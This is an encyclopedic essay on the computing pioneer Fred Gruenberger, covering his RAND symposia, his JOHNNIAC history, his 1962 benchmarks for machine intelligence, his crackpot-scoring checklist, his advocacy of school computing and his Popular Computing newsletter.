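# Fred Gruenberger: his work in computing and his views on thinking machines

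## Who was Fred Gruenberger, and what did he do at RAND?

Fred Joseph Gruenberger (1918–1998) was an American computing specialist, editor and teacher. He began working with calculating machinery in 1943 and retired as a professor of computer science forty years later. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, he organised a yearly discussion among prominent people in the new industry, edited the transcripts, and wrote a history of the computer RAND built for itself. He also founded two computing newsletters. In 1962 he published a short essay on machine intelligence, in which he asked people who denied that machines could think to say in advance what would convince them.

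The order of his career comes mostly from his obituary, one paragraph in an August 1998 *Los Angeles Times* column headed *Dr. Francesco Crucitti; Surgeon to the Pope*. He studied mathematics at the University of Wisconsin and came to computing as a wartime cryptographer. He then supervised a computing laboratory at Wisconsin, and in the 1950s he worked for General Electric's Hanford Atomic Products Operation in Richland, Washington. He founded the newsletter *Computing News* and joined RAND in 1957. He became a professor at California State University, Northridge, in 1970, started a second newsletter, *Popular Computing*, in 1973, and retired in 1983. The obituary gives no years for his work at the laboratory or at Hanford, and it doesn't describe his cryptography work. He was still supervising the laboratory in 1952, when his first known book came out, so he probably moved to Hanford after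 that.

### Cards, plug boards and stored programs

The University of Wisconsin Press published the book, the *Computing Manual*, and teachers used it to show students how to work IBM's machines. In 1952 these were mostly punched-card machines, which sorted, added and printed data held as holes in cards. Businesses bought them for payrolls and accounts, and scientists used them widely for calculation before electronic computers.

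On a standard IBM card, each of the eighty columns held one digit, and the position of the hole in the column gave its value. As the card moved through the machine, a metal brush made contact through the hole and sent an electrical pulse down a wire. The operator controlled where the pulse went by hand-wiring a panel of sockets called a plug board, and different formulas needed different wiring. One wire might carry the digit from column 10 to a counter, which added it to a running total, and another might carry the total to the printer. To sum the products of two lists of numbers, an operator punched one pair on each card and ran the deck through a machine wired to multiply each pair and punch the answer into the same card. The operator then ran the deck through a second machine wired to add up the answers.

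Conditional steps were awkward to wire. Willis Ware, an engineer who led the design of RAND's own computer, describes one remedy in *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008). Operators could combine the contacts of the machines' relays to make simple logical decisions, but RAND's calculations needed more such decisions than the manufacturer had allowed for. Staff therefore spliced small diodes into ordinary plug-board wires so that current could pass in only one direction, and used two of these wires to make a logical AND or OR.

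A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so the operator changes the job by reading in new instructions instead of rewiring the machine. A program can also alter its own instructions while it runs. Early machines like the one RAND built depended on this. A former user explains on Ed Thelen's page *Johnniac* that these machines could work through a list of numbers only by changing the address inside an instruction on each pass.

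*The computing history you didn't know about*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's mathematics department, claims that the *Computing Manual* was the first document to show how computers could do mathematics. The department is writing about its own laboratory, and the claim looks too strong, since the astronomer Wallace Eckert had published a book on scientific calculation with punched cards in 1940. If the department means stored-program computers, the claim is still doubtful, because it links the *Manual*'s diagrams to a photograph of Gruenberger and a student at work in the laboratory and calls the diagrams "breadboard schematics", which sounds like plug-board wiring. It is easier to accept that the book was an early one. The department says the Centre for Computing History counts it among the oldest in its collection.

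### *Computing News* and *Datamation*

Gruenberger's first newsletter, *Computing News*, came out on the 1st and 15th of each month. Lost Media Wiki volunteers have found only two issues, numbers 216 and 217, both from March 1962. They also found catalogue cards at the US Copyright Office. The earliest, for issue 36 of 1 September 1954, lists Gruenberger as the sole copyright holder, while later cards list *Computing News* itself. The first issue probably appeared on 15 March 1953, since counting back from each of the three issues with firm dates (36, 147 and 217) gives that date if the newsletter never missed an issue.

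By 1962 Jackson W. Granholm was publishing and editing the newsletter from Thousand Oaks, California. The two surviving issues are mostly true stories from the computing world. One reports a demonstration by the computer maker UNIVAC, which had asked well-known authors for their thoughts on various topics and stored the answers in a machine for visitors to call up. Each issue also has a comic story by a "Dr. P.Y. Reebe". In one of them, a man named Henry Glitch takes a fictional LDZ-40 computer to a casino, lets it play his poker hands, and loses. Both issues date from Granholm's time. It is unknown what Gruenberger printed while the newsletter was his, or when he gave it up.

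There is even less evidence that he helped found *Datamation*, which became one of the computer industry's main trade magazines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison quotes a later blog post, *Gruenberger's prime path*, as saying that he "was involved in the startup" of the magazine, but gives no details of his role. He did have a lasting connection with the magazine, which published his 1962 essay and, in March 1972, his article "Problems and Priorities" (*Datamation*, 1972).

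### At RAND

RAND began as a US Air Force project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948. Its computing department was first called the Numerical Analysis Department and later the Computer Sciences Department. According to Ware, the department supplied the rest of RAND with computing and also did its own research. That research produced, among other things, a tablet for drawing directly into a computer and an early system that let several people share one computer from typewriters.

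Robert Patrick, a long-time consultant to the department, recalled in a note that Ware prints that Gruenberger was "into academic usage, not hardware or software". According to Patrick, Gruenberger worked on prime numbers. He also obtained a small computer, an IBM 1620, had it installed at RAND, and used it on academic problems. He tried to interest RAND in videotape, with little success. Patrick, who admired Gruenberger, wrote down these memories some forty years later.

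Patrick most admired the RAND symposium, the invited discussion among computing specialists that Gruenberger organised and edited for publication. Ware thought the idea probably came from private talks between Gruenberger and Paul Armer, the department head. Gruenberger did most of the work. He got RAND's approval each year, chose and invited the guests, drew up the agenda, taped the day's talk and had it transcribed into what Patrick called "inch-thick books". The guests were senior managers, researchers and, in Ware's word, "gadflies". Over the years they included the computer designer Gene Amdahl; the mathematician Richard Hamming; Jean Sammet, who worked on programming languages; and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA.

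Patrick said such a meeting was worth having because colleges had no computer science courses, and the only instruction in the field came from manufacturers who wanted to sell machines. Competitors who were "cutting each other's throats" could at least talk for a day at RAND. An interviewer later asked Patrick whether these discussions had led to anything in the wider world. He could name only the drawing tablet, which was not a commercial success, but said he was sure there had been more.

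There were eighteen symposia in all, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's guide to the transcripts, which SNAC reproduces in *Rand Symposium*. The title of Gruenberger's own *History of Eighteen Symposia* (1980) gives the same number. The guide dates the first meeting to 1958, on the day before a large computer conference. RAND sponsored the series through 1968, and Northridge then took it over until 1976, when the group decided that the symposia were no longer useful. Ware wrote of only "(probably) five years in the early 1960s", and Patrick also thought that Gruenberger had held five. But RAND published a transcript of a "Tenth Annual" meeting about the teaching of computing, held on 13 November 1967, as Gruenberger's *The Tenth RAND Computing Symposium* (1968).

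The numbering is consistent with annual meetings starting in 1958, which would put the fifth in 1962, the tenth in 1967 and the eleventh, RAND's last, in 1968. There were eighteen meetings in nineteen years, so one of the years after the move to Northridge had no meeting. Ware and Patrick were probably remembering the meetings up to 1962, the last year in which Patrick took part. According to SNAC's *Rand Symposium records, 1958-1976*, the Institute's collection has only a synopsis of the first meeting, but verbatim and edited transcripts of the second to the eleventh, all edited by Gruenberger.

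### The 1962 session

The fifth symposium is the easiest to follow because much of it was published. The tape produced a 208-page manuscript. The nineteen participants cut what they did not want in print, and the magazine's editors shortened the rest for *Datamation* (1962), which published it as *The RAND Symposium: 1962* in October and November. The participants came from IBM, RCA, Honeywell, Burroughs, the Air Force, the University of Michigan and RAND itself. Patrick chaired the symposium.

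The year before, the guests had picked their own topics, but this time the only subject was common programming languages. A programming language lets people write a job in something like algebra or English, and a compiler, which is itself a program, translates the result into the instructions of a particular machine. FORTRAN served mainly for scientific work and COBOL for business. The question was whether the industry should settle on languages that would run on every maker's computers. It was urgent because the Department of Defense had in effect begun to answer it. Patrick read out a directive that, from the end of 1962, the department would choose its new computers from those that had a COBOL compiler, unless a machine's intended use would not benefit from one. He thought this "could be a hell of a big mistake". Armer observed that two rival business languages were already dead. Joe Cunningham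 of the Air Force replied that a single language was good for the department because some installations had five or six hundred programs, with over a million instructions, to convert whenever they changed machines.

Much of the day's discussion was about whether a language could be independent of the machine. Howard Bromberg of RCA mentioned a survey that had found about ninety common languages. Patrick said he could not think of one that was truly independent. Dick Talmadge of IBM distinguished the description of a language, which can be independent of any machine, from the compiler, which cannot. Patrick replied that the compiler's limits also restrict the language. A programmer on a machine with long words might use thirty-character data names, and a machine whose compiler allowed only six characters could not accept the program, even though both machines nominally used COBOL.

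As an experiment, Dan McCracken, a consultant and textbook writer, had written two COBOL programs with identical procedures and results. The only difference was a slight change in the description of the data. One ran in about eight seconds and the other in eighty. He took this as proof that COBOL "can't be used by clods", since the programmer still had to know how a binary machine stores letters. Barry Gordon of IBM replied that it showed clods could use COBOL, "but with disastrous results". Gordon had the stronger argument, because the slow program was legal and nothing in the language warned its author.

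George Armerding of RAND then complained that nobody had mentioned compiling time. He granted that most users would accept slow compilation to get a fast program. Talmadge disagreed, because many jobs ran only once or twice, and compiling them took longer than running them. Armer remarked that the first FORTRAN produced efficient programs but compiled very slowly, and that IBM seemed to be heading toward the opposite extreme with the newer version for the IBM 7090.

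The compilers' faults had something to do with the people who wrote them. McCracken had talked to a manager with about fifty programmers, of whom six had three or four years' experience and the rest averaged less than one. The manager agreed that he would be better off with three people but said he could not get them. Tom Cheatham, whose company built compilers, never put more than two or three people on one. When Gruenberger asked what kind of people they were, Cheatham said they averaged six to eight years' experience. Ascher Opler, of the firm Computer Usage, said it mattered who wrote a compiler because a clumsy loop in an ordinary program hurts only that program, while the same mistake in a compiler hurts everyone who uses it.

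Gruenberger spoke only a handful of times in the first instalment, but he changed the discussion when he said that attempts at a common language had a "very short half-life". When IBM sent out a new FORTRAN tape, he said, everybody had the same language "for about five minutes", until each installation thought of something to add. RAND's version had diverged about two years earlier, and its FORTRAN programs could no longer run anywhere else. Installations still had only some of the training in common. Gordon objected to the word "everybody", since Gruenberger was talking only about owners of the 7090, but then conceded that the other machines made things worse. Dick Clippinger of Honeywell, who sat on the committee trying to standardise FORTRAN, ALGOL and COBOL, called the point "quite pertinent" and doubted that the committee could learn fast enough to get results on any of them.

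But Gruenberger was not against common languages. When Patrick suggested that only the Defense Department needed one, Gruenberger brought up Westinghouse, which had decided to use COBOL throughout the company. He could also be rude. During a discussion of writing languages for old machines, he asked whether that meant "one of these days we're going to get FORTRAN for the 7090". Gordon, of IBM, asked if they could delete the remark. The magazine printed it, a few pages before Gruenberger's essay on machine intelligence.

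### *The History of the JOHNNIAC*

RAND's computing department kept few records. When Ware tried to reconstruct its work decades later, he found no known publication for many projects: "There are only memories." Gruenberger had started recording the history of computing much earlier. In the first months of 1958, soon after he arrived, he gave a talk to a local club covering the years 1942 to 1957, which he later printed as *A Short History of Digital Computing in Southern California* (1980). His longest piece of history, *The history of the Johnniac* (1968), was a 131-page RAND memorandum funded by the Air Force.

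The JOHNNIAC was a stored-program computer that RAND built on John von Neumann's design and ran from 1953 to 1966. Von Neumann, the mathematician who had led the parent project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, objected to the name. According to the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC in operation*, John Williams of RAND overruled him, saying "there are lots of Johns in the world".

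Gruenberger joined RAND when the machine was about four years old, so he had not seen it built. He worked from documents and from the recollections of those involved, according to the abstract of the 1979 reprint in the *Annals of the History of Computing*. The text that RAND published in 1968 includes a memo Williams wrote in June 1953 about the Selectron, a vacuum tube that stored 256 bits. RAND would soon own a hundred of them, and Williams was weighing how many to rely on. Eighty tubes would hold 512 words of memory and forty would hold 256, but the machine could manage with twenty "if really pressed". He hoped the Selectrons would work for at least a year before something better came along, and that is roughly how long RAND used them.

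It is uncertain when the JOHNNIAC first ran. Mort Bernstein, who wrote programs for the machine, dated its first operation to the first half of 1953 in a timeline on Thelen's page, but added that no one seemed to know the exact date. The same page includes a passage from the July 1980 *Annals*, the issue in which Gruenberger's 1958 talk appeared. The passage gives February 1954 as the date the JOHNNIAC was "on the air", with calculating prime numbers as one of its first tests. The two dates may refer to different events, a first run and the beginning of regular service. The "thirteen-year life" in Gruenberger's abstract counts from 1953.

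According to Bernstein's timeline, RAND then replaced the Selectrons with 4,096 words of magnetic core memory, and the machine was back in service by March 1955. From 1956 its engineers replaced parts of the vacuum-tube circuitry with transistors. The prototype of the drawing tablet arrived in 1961. In 1962 the engineers used two spare bits in each instruction to give programs a new way of addressing memory. This broke a number of library programs whose programmers had been using those bits as private markers, so the engineers had to add a switch to turn the new addressing off. RAND retired the machine on 11 February 1966, after 51,349 hours on the meter shown in the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC*. Its users had included Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence.

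Later writers have used Gruenberger as a source on points that nobody else wrote down at the time. In *The JOHNNIAC in 1955*, the operations-research society INFORMS quotes his description of this family of machines as "hand built, individually adapted", each with its own peculiarities. *The Burroughs 205*, a web history of early computing in California, recommends the 1958 talk for its account of who wanted the machines, chiefly the region's aircraft industry. He also kept at least one of the parts, the Computer History Museum's *Johnniac Selectron Tube*, which was his gift.

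## How did he think disputed claims about machines and science should be tested?

Gruenberger wanted people to choose their test before they saw the result. He argued for this in *Benchmarks in artificial intelligence* (1962), a thirteen-page RAND paper. *Datamation* ran it that October with the line "for negativists only" under the title. "Negativist" was Paul Armer's word for someone who denies that machines can think.

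Armer had complained in a 1960 paper that negativists would accept only feats that few people ever manage. They criticized music composed by computers for not being as good as Mozart's or Chopin's. At a meeting in England, one man refused to believe that machines could think until one proved Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody had proved it at the time, so Armer pointed out that by that standard no human being had ever thought either. Proving the theorem would have been good evidence that a machine could think, but failing to prove it would have been no evidence that it couldn't. Machines can now meet this kind of demand, though most people still can't. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved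 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

Richard Hamming of Bell Laboratories had made a similar point about people who define thinking as what Newton did when he discovered gravitation. He asked his readers to devise the minimum test they would accept as showing that a machine can think. Hamming had not managed to devise one that satisfied him, and he had begun to wonder whether thinking lies in how something is done rather than in the result.

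Gruenberger's essay is his attempt at Hamming's exercise. He held that a machine had only to duplicate what a person does when he claims to be thinking, which Gruenberger believed was nearly always choosing between two or more possibilities. The machine did not have to surpass everybody, match a rare genius or even be original. He therefore defined a benchmark as a well-defined, low-level decision that most people can make and computers cannot yet. He ruled out any task that less than one per cent of the population could perform, and he required the negativist to name the task in advance.

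### The seven tasks

The first was a doodle that Gruenberger drew on ruled paper while talking on the telephone. He drew a line that started at a point S and followed the printed grid without overlapping itself. The line had to stay bunched around S, and wandering off into the empty part of the page was "no fair". He could fill a sheet during a long call with hardly any mental effort, yet he kept having to make decisions. At one corner, for example, he could not turn south because the line would have had no way out. He was sure that a computer could draw such patterns, but said that nobody had programmed one to do it and that it wasn't easy. If readers found the example too trivial, he invited them to draw the flowchart.

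A program can do it by keeping a record of the grid crossings that the line has already used and repeating three steps:

1. List the neighbouring crossings that the line has not used.
2. From each of these, spread outward through unused crossings, neighbour by neighbour. If the spread reaches the blank paper around the drawing, the move is safe. If it runs out of crossings first, the move leads into a pocket, and the program rejects it.
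3. Pick one of the safe moves, favouring those nearest to S, and mark the new crossing as used.

The line cannot trap itself as long as blank paper remains. If an open route leads from the present position to the blank paper, the first crossing on that route is a safe move, and the rest of the route is still open after the program makes that move. The program needs little memory. A sheet with fifty crossings one way and forty the other has 2,000, which would have fitted into the JOHNNIAC's 4,096 words even at one word per crossing.

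But a program could satisfy Gruenberger's written rules much more simply, by drawing a square spiral outward from S. The spiral never overlaps itself, stays packed around S and always has a way out, and the program can draw it without weighing any alternatives. To draw something that looks like his doodle, the program has to choose partly at random in the third step. So even in the simplest of the seven tasks, a machine could pass the stated test without making the decisions the test was supposed to detect, which is what worried Hamming.

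The second task was chess. No program ranked as a chess master in 1962, so Gruenberger asked the negativists to decide at once whether they would concede when one did. He also drew on John Williams of RAND, who had written that the human brain was an item of "random design" for survival, and that outthinking the sabre-toothed tiger did not prove it was much good at abstract thought. Gruenberger reasoned that human experience of chess could show only that some people play better than others, and that perhaps nobody plays well. He therefore saw two benchmarks, a program that plays better than any person does and, beyond that, one that plays better than any person could.

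IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and today's chess programs are far stronger than any human player. This bears out Gruenberger's suspicion about human chess. His second benchmark is harder to apply because nobody knows how well a person could play with better training, but players can at least be compared by their wins and losses.

Translation has no such clear measure of success, so Gruenberger devised a demanding test for the third task. A computer would translate idiomatic Russian, chosen at random from some field, into idiomatic English with the same meaning. A second program would then translate the English back into Russian, and the result had to correspond closely to the original. Computers could not yet convert ILLIAC programs into IBM 7090 code, although both machines' codes were perfectly precise.

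Translating the English back into Russian is a weak test by itself. A program that swapped each Russian word for a fixed English one could produce terrible English and still recover the original perfectly by reversing the swaps. The requirement that the English be idiomatic and mean the same thing rules this out, and somebody who knows both languages has to judge whether it does. Hamming thought the main obstacle to machine translation was the question of what the author meant, and he wasn't certain that this was always a real question. Gruenberger suggested that research might show the trouble to be the "sloppy" way people say what they mean. If they learned to say it better, machines might translate much better than humans did.

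For the fourth task he imagined a library containing all English poetry and asked who wrote a line he had just invented, "and that simple arch, which bridges roaring rapids". A computer could store all the poetry on tape and compare it with the line word by word, but Gruenberger didn't like that solution because it was slow, expensive and unlike the way people work. English professors and librarians could do the job fairly quickly and reliably, at trivial cost, by some process that nobody understood. He wanted researchers to find out what that process was.

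The line he invented weakens his argument here. A professor who doesn't recognise it can only say so, and may suspect that a minor poet wrote it. The machine's slow search can establish that the line is nowhere in the library. If the test is whether the answer is right, the search he rejected does better than the professor's recall, which he admired. He could reject the search only by looking at how the machine got its answer, although his other tests are mostly based on results.

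The remaining three tasks were about recognising patterns. People often rang Gruenberger's office and said "Have you got a minute?" without giving a name, because they assumed he knew them. He could identify perhaps fifty callers that way, and about three from the word "Hi!" alone. Since the question was almost always the same, he had to recognise callers by how they said it. He estimated that the other information in that one second of speech, such as pitch, overtones and timing, came to about 1,000 bits. Picking one voice out of fifty takes fewer than six bits (2⁶ is 64), far less than the speech contains. The hard part is finding the few features that stay the same when a caller has a cold or a bad line, and noticing when the caller is a stranger.

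The sixth task, probably the best example in the essay, was to find a roadside sign marking the turnoff to his department's buffet dance, at a country club off the Pacific Coast Highway about halfway between Malibu and Ventura. Gruenberger did not know the sign's wording, lettering, size or colour, which side of the road it was on, or whether it was spelled correctly, and there would be hundreds of other signs along the way. "But I can find that sign," he wrote. Unlike the telephone voices, which he had heard before, the sign was new to him. He would have to recognize it by its purpose, which takes some knowledge of clubs, dances and the kind of notice people put up for them.

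The last task was to authenticate the signature on a cheque. Banks had to do this millions of times a day, and Gruenberger liked the example because people were known to do it badly. The first machine to succeed might well do better than the best human efforts.

Computers now translate Russian, identify speakers, read road signs and check signatures as ordinary commercial services. They might still fail some of his tests as he worded them, especially the round trip through two languages, which he doubted many human translators could pass.

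### Would success settle the argument?

Three of the seven tasks break the rule against rare skills, because far fewer than one person in a hundred is a chess master, a trained Russian interpreter or a professor of English. Gruenberger could have asked for chess at an ordinary player's level, but programs could already play a little chess by then, and the benchmark would have looked less impressive.

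Doodling, recognising a voice, finding a sign and checking a signature do follow the rule. But Gruenberger had set out to duplicate what people do when they claim to be thinking, and hardly anyone would claim to be thinking while recognising a friend on the telephone. A negativist could concede all four tasks and say that they showed perception or habit. The skills that people readily call thinking, such as master chess, tend to be ones that few people have. This makes it hard to satisfy both of his conditions at once, and he did not discuss the difficulty.

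He expected some people to move from denial to acceptance and the rest to go on doubting. After going through the list, he asked whether the argument would be won once a computer had performed any number of such tasks, and answered, "Somehow, I doubt it". He joked that the ability to doubt was itself an act of thinking that everyone shares, so perhaps it belonged on the list.

He took his explanation from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who had called intelligence "a chimera". According to Minsky, people stop regarding an action as intelligent once they understand it. Gruenberger's own example was solving ten simultaneous linear equations to twenty digits in ten seconds. He said people in Newton's day would without question have called this thinking, if they had decided before it was done. By 1962 it was a routine job for a computer.

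This is why he wanted the negativists to commit to a test in advance. People who wait to see what machines can do before naming a test can always pick something machines can't do yet. If they name the test beforehand, others can at least see when they change it.

But people who abandon a test after a machine passes it are not always dishonest. Someone might sincerely believe in 1962 that nobody could play master chess without thinking, and then learn that a machine did it largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. That person has learned something about chess as well as about the machine, and it seems reasonable to conclude that the old test was a bad one. Committing to the test in advance would rule out that conclusion. And if thinking depends on how a thing is done, as Hamming suspected, no list of results can settle whether a machine thinks, no matter who draws it up or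 when. Gruenberger quoted Hamming's suspicion but never answered it. The fairest reply on his behalf is that people who care about the method should also say in advance which methods would count. Otherwise they can reject each method as soon as they understand it, as Minsky described.

Gruenberger saw no conflict between his proposal and the test that the mathematician Alan Turing had published in 1950. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. If Gruenberger couldn't tell the computer from the human over a Teletype line, he would conclude that there was intelligence there. He would also accept a symphony composed by a machine as evidence of intelligence. But he objected to treating such feats as the minimum a machine must do to count as intelligent.

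Turing's machine, however, has to pass for human, so it would reveal itself as a machine if it played chess better than any person, whereas Gruenberger's benchmarks allow machines to do better than people. His list also allows partial success, because a machine can manage the signatures and fail at the poetry, while Turing's interrogator gives a single verdict on a whole conversation.

None of this alarmed him. He wrote that he would be "elated" to find an artificial intelligence at the other end of the line, since he had one or two problems for a better mind than his own. The essay does not discuss danger. It comes closest in another remark by Williams, who wondered how people would motivate advanced machines and said he would be astonished if they had to threaten the machines with tigers.

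### *A Measure for Crackpots*

In December 1962 RAND issued another short paper by Gruenberger on how to judge disputed claims, this time in science. *A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962) grew out of an argument with Hamming and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, and it set out a checklist for telling a scientist's work from a crackpot's. RAND's paper series was for work that its staff usually did on their own time, and it did not require rigorous peer review. The journal *Science* later published *A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1964) in three pages.

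The checklist has thirteen items. Five are familiar from accounts of scientific method: public verifiability, predictability, controlled experimentation, Occam's razor (preferring the simpler explanation) and fruitfulness. The next four are authority, communication, humility and open-mindedness. The last four are signs of the crackpot: paranoia, a "dollar complex", a "statistics compulsion" and the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that because people laughed at the steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton and he was right, a man people laugh at today must be right too.

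Each item carries points, and the total runs from 0 to 100, with high scores indicating science. No single item is decisive. Gruenberger tried the list on a universally recognised scientist, a widely discredited crackpot and the advocates of extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to learn things without the known senses. He chose the advocates because their standing was still debated.

Trying a new measure on two known cases before the disputed one is sensible, but it tests very little here. If the scientist does better than the crackpot on every item, he will score higher whatever the weights are. The weights matter for the group in the middle. Suppose all thirteen items counted equally and a theory passed ten, failing only verifiability, predictability and controlled experiments. It would score about 77 out of 100, which looks respectable even though nothing supports the theory.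 If those three items counted double, the same theory would score 62.5. Without a reason to prefer one set of weights, neither score is more correct.

Gruenberger acknowledged this, calling his scores "personal, arbitrary, and biased" and telling readers to fill in their own values instead of quibbling over his. That is honest, but it undercuts the claim in RAND's abstract that the method can assign a metric to a theory's merits. Two readers with different weights could rank the same theories differently and would be unable to settle the disagreement by arithmetic. The list also mixes a theory's merits with its proposer's personal traits, such as arrogance, humility, and open-mindedness, which don't determine whether the theory is true.

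Philosophers later wrote many lists of this kind. Fasce (2017), in *What do we mean when we speak of pseudoscience?*, compared twenty-one of them and called Gruenberger the forerunner of the approach, although the chemist Irving Langmuir had given an earlier list in a 1953 talk. According to Fasce, Gruenberger's list is the only one that produces an explicit numerical score, though the paper describes the scale backwards. Fasce's two main objections were that Gruenberger chose the items because he thought them important, without a theory behind the choice, and that he had no principle for ranking them. In Fasce's view, both problems have persisted.

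Fasce also objected to particular items, arguing that requiring repeatable results would exclude much of social science and that requiring openness to outside review would exclude private and military research. These objections are stronger against lists that require every item. On Gruenberger's list, a secret but well-run experiment loses some points and can make them up on other items.

The usual alternative in 1962 was to apply a single criterion. The philosopher Karl Popper, for example, held that a scientific statement must be able to conflict with some possible observation. But people have tested and refuted astrology's claims, so astrology seems to meet this criterion. In *What Is Pseudoscience?*, Bunge (1984) concluded that every attempt to define science by one feature had failed and that several features had to be checked. Gruenberger had taken this view earlier than many philosophers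 did.

Longer lists of criteria have not solved the problem of how to weight them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* includes Gruenberger's 1964 article among many lists of criteria, and describes a 2022 proposal to add up weighted criteria and set a cut-off, much as he had done. It concludes that nobody seems to have a principled way to choose the weights. Fasce collected seventy different criteria from the lists he studied, far too many for anyone to use.

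Larry Laudan, another philosopher, argued in 1983 that trying to separate science from non-science was a mistake, because the evidence for a claim matters and whether it counts as "scientific" does not. He was right that a score cannot replace the evidence. A checklist can still help someone decide which unsolicited theories to read first, and rough weights may be good enough for that.

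## What did he teach, and what was Popular Computing?

Gruenberger argued for teaching computing in high schools when few colleges taught it. He made the case in three short RAND papers between 1962 and 1965, well before he became a professor.

The first, *Computer Training and Education* (Gruenberger, 1962), described how training masses of people in computing differed from training them in any other skill, and why it was difficult. Employers already felt the shortage of experienced programmers. At that year's RAND symposium, Dan McCracken told a story about a manager whose programmers were mostly inexperienced.

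In the same paper Gruenberger suggested that manufacturers should soon abandon the educational discount on computers. This was a bold proposal to make to colleges. In the 1950s IBM had offered universities its 650 computer at up to 60 per cent off if they taught computing courses, and many universities got their first machine that way. But a discount that large distorts the choice of machine. Suppose two computers do the same work, one with a list price of $100,000 and the other $50,000. With 60 per cent off the first, the university pays $40,000 for it, and so buys the machine that costs everyone else twice as much. Its students then learn on that machine and take their habits to their employers. The argument for the discount is that many schools could not have paid full price.

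A year later, Gruenberger took up the question of cost himself in *The Why and How of Computing in the Secondary Schools* (Gruenberger, 1963), which argued for putting computing in the high school curriculum. It discussed how a school could get a computer, why it should teach computing, the main types of problem it could use a computer to solve, and where the subject belonged in the curriculum. That placement affects what pupils learn. If computing is taught as part of mathematics, pupils will mostly see numerical problems, but a teacher who already knows the mathematics can take the class. A separate course can also cover sorting, record-keeping and games, but the school has to find someone to teach it.

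By 1965, secondary schools had been using stored-program computers for five years. In *The Role of the Computer in Secondary Schools* (Gruenberger, 1965), he reported that "a pattern of solid academic courses" had emerged and gave eight reasons for continuing. Schools could just as easily have taught computing as a trade, like typing, but a trade course built around one machine would have dated quickly. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and programs for its older computers would not run on the new machines without special provision.

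His colleagues had still not settled these questions two years later. The tenth RAND symposium, in November 1967, was about the teaching of computing. The guests discussed whom to teach, at what grade to begin, the training of programmers and teachers, and what to advise high schools, junior colleges and trade schools that wanted to start. Gruenberger published the edited transcript as "serious but unprepared thoughts", and it does not establish what worked in classrooms. But if specialists were still debating the right grade in 1967, the pattern he had seen in 1965 was probably limited to a small number of schools.

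Finding teachers was arguably harder than finding machines. By then a school could rent time on a distant computer through a typewriter terminal and a telephone line, as schools near Dartmouth College in New Hampshire were doing, but anyone who could program well enough to teach it could earn more in industry. Recorded lessons could help by bringing one good teacher to many classrooms. Gruenberger had tried without much success to interest RAND in videotape. According to the Los Angeles Times, he produced several films and videotapes for organisations including National Educational Television, the forerunner of the public broadcaster PBS.

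In 1970 he joined Northridge, then called San Fernando Valley State College, where he taught computer science for thirteen years. The evidence for what he thought students should do comes mainly from his books and newsletter.

### How many books did he write?

The Los Angeles Times credits Gruenberger with 29 books. The science writer Brian Hayes, quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says "at least a dozen". Hayes was giving a minimum, so the two counts are consistent. The most likely reason for the large gap is that Gruenberger put his name to two different kinds of book.

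Some of Gruenberger's books were textbooks. He and McCracken wrote *Introduction to Electronic Computers* (1963), which taught problem solving on the IBM 1620, the small machine he had got installed at RAND. He and George Jaffray wrote *Problems for Computer Solution* (1965), a collection of problems for students to program. *Computing with Mini Computers* covered the smaller, cheaper machines that laboratories and college departments began buying in the late 1960s.

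He also edited collections of what other people had said at meetings. The library catalogue EconBiz lists *Computers and Communications: Toward a Computer Utility* (1968), from a three-day symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 1967. A "computer utility" was a company that would sell computing over telephone lines, much as a power company sells electricity, so that customers would not need their own machines. The catalogue also lists *Expanding Use of Computers in the 70's* (1971), on markets, needs and technology, which appears to be another such collection.

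The figure of 29 is best taken as a count of everything with his name on the cover, though the obituary doesn't say who did the counting. Counting only the books he wrote gives a much smaller number than including the proceedings. Revised editions could raise the total further, and so could counting the same book twice. EconBiz, for example, has two entries for *Computers and Communications*, one with the details of the symposium and one without.

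### The newsletter

Hayes described *Popular Computing* as a monthly newsletter in which Gruenberger distributed "his musings". A typical issue had 16 or 20 typewritten pages, which he stapled, folded, stamped and mailed.

Popular Computing probably began in April 1973. The number-sequence reference work OEIS cites issue 42, of September 1976, and issue 56, of November 1977, both from Calabasas, California. Counting back a month at a time from either issue gives the same starting date, so Gruenberger seems not to have missed a month between them. According to the obituary, he published it for nine years. At twelve issues a year, that makes about 108 issues and between 1,700 and 2,200 pages, nearly all produced while he was teaching at Northridge.

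The obituary also says that he expanded the circulation to subscribers in 49 countries. That is impressive for a newsletter he stapled and mailed, but the obituary doesn't say how many subscribers there were, and many of those countries may have had only one. In 1973 most readers would have needed a computer at work or at a university to try anything in it, because the Altair, the first widely sold kit for a home computer, did not appear until 1975.

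Hayes thought that Gruenberger "may well have been the first blogger on computational topics", and that the newsletter was always worth reading. The comparison suits the newsletter's form, since one man wrote regularly about whatever interested him for people who shared the interest. It is less certain that *Popular Computing* was the first publication of this kind, and the strongest earlier candidate may be *Computing News*, which Gruenberger himself had been putting out since the 1950s.

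The newsletter is easy to confuse with *Popular Computing*, a magazine McGraw-Hill published from Peterborough, New Hampshire, in the 1980s, especially since the obituary calls Gruenberger a "Magazine Founder". The McGraw-Hill magazine was a glossy monthly full of advertisements, with reviews of home computers and software for people deciding what to buy. Gruenberger's newsletter was for people who already had a computer to use and wanted something interesting to do with it.

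### A problem from *Popular Computing*

In 1977 the newsletter was looking for problems that a computer could solve better than any other tool, and preferably ones that nothing else could solve, according to MathWorks' *Find numbers in the Popular Computing Z-sequence*, a programming exercise that reuses one of them. This requirement excludes payroll, which clerks can do by hand, and most textbook algebra exercises, which a formula solves faster than a program does.

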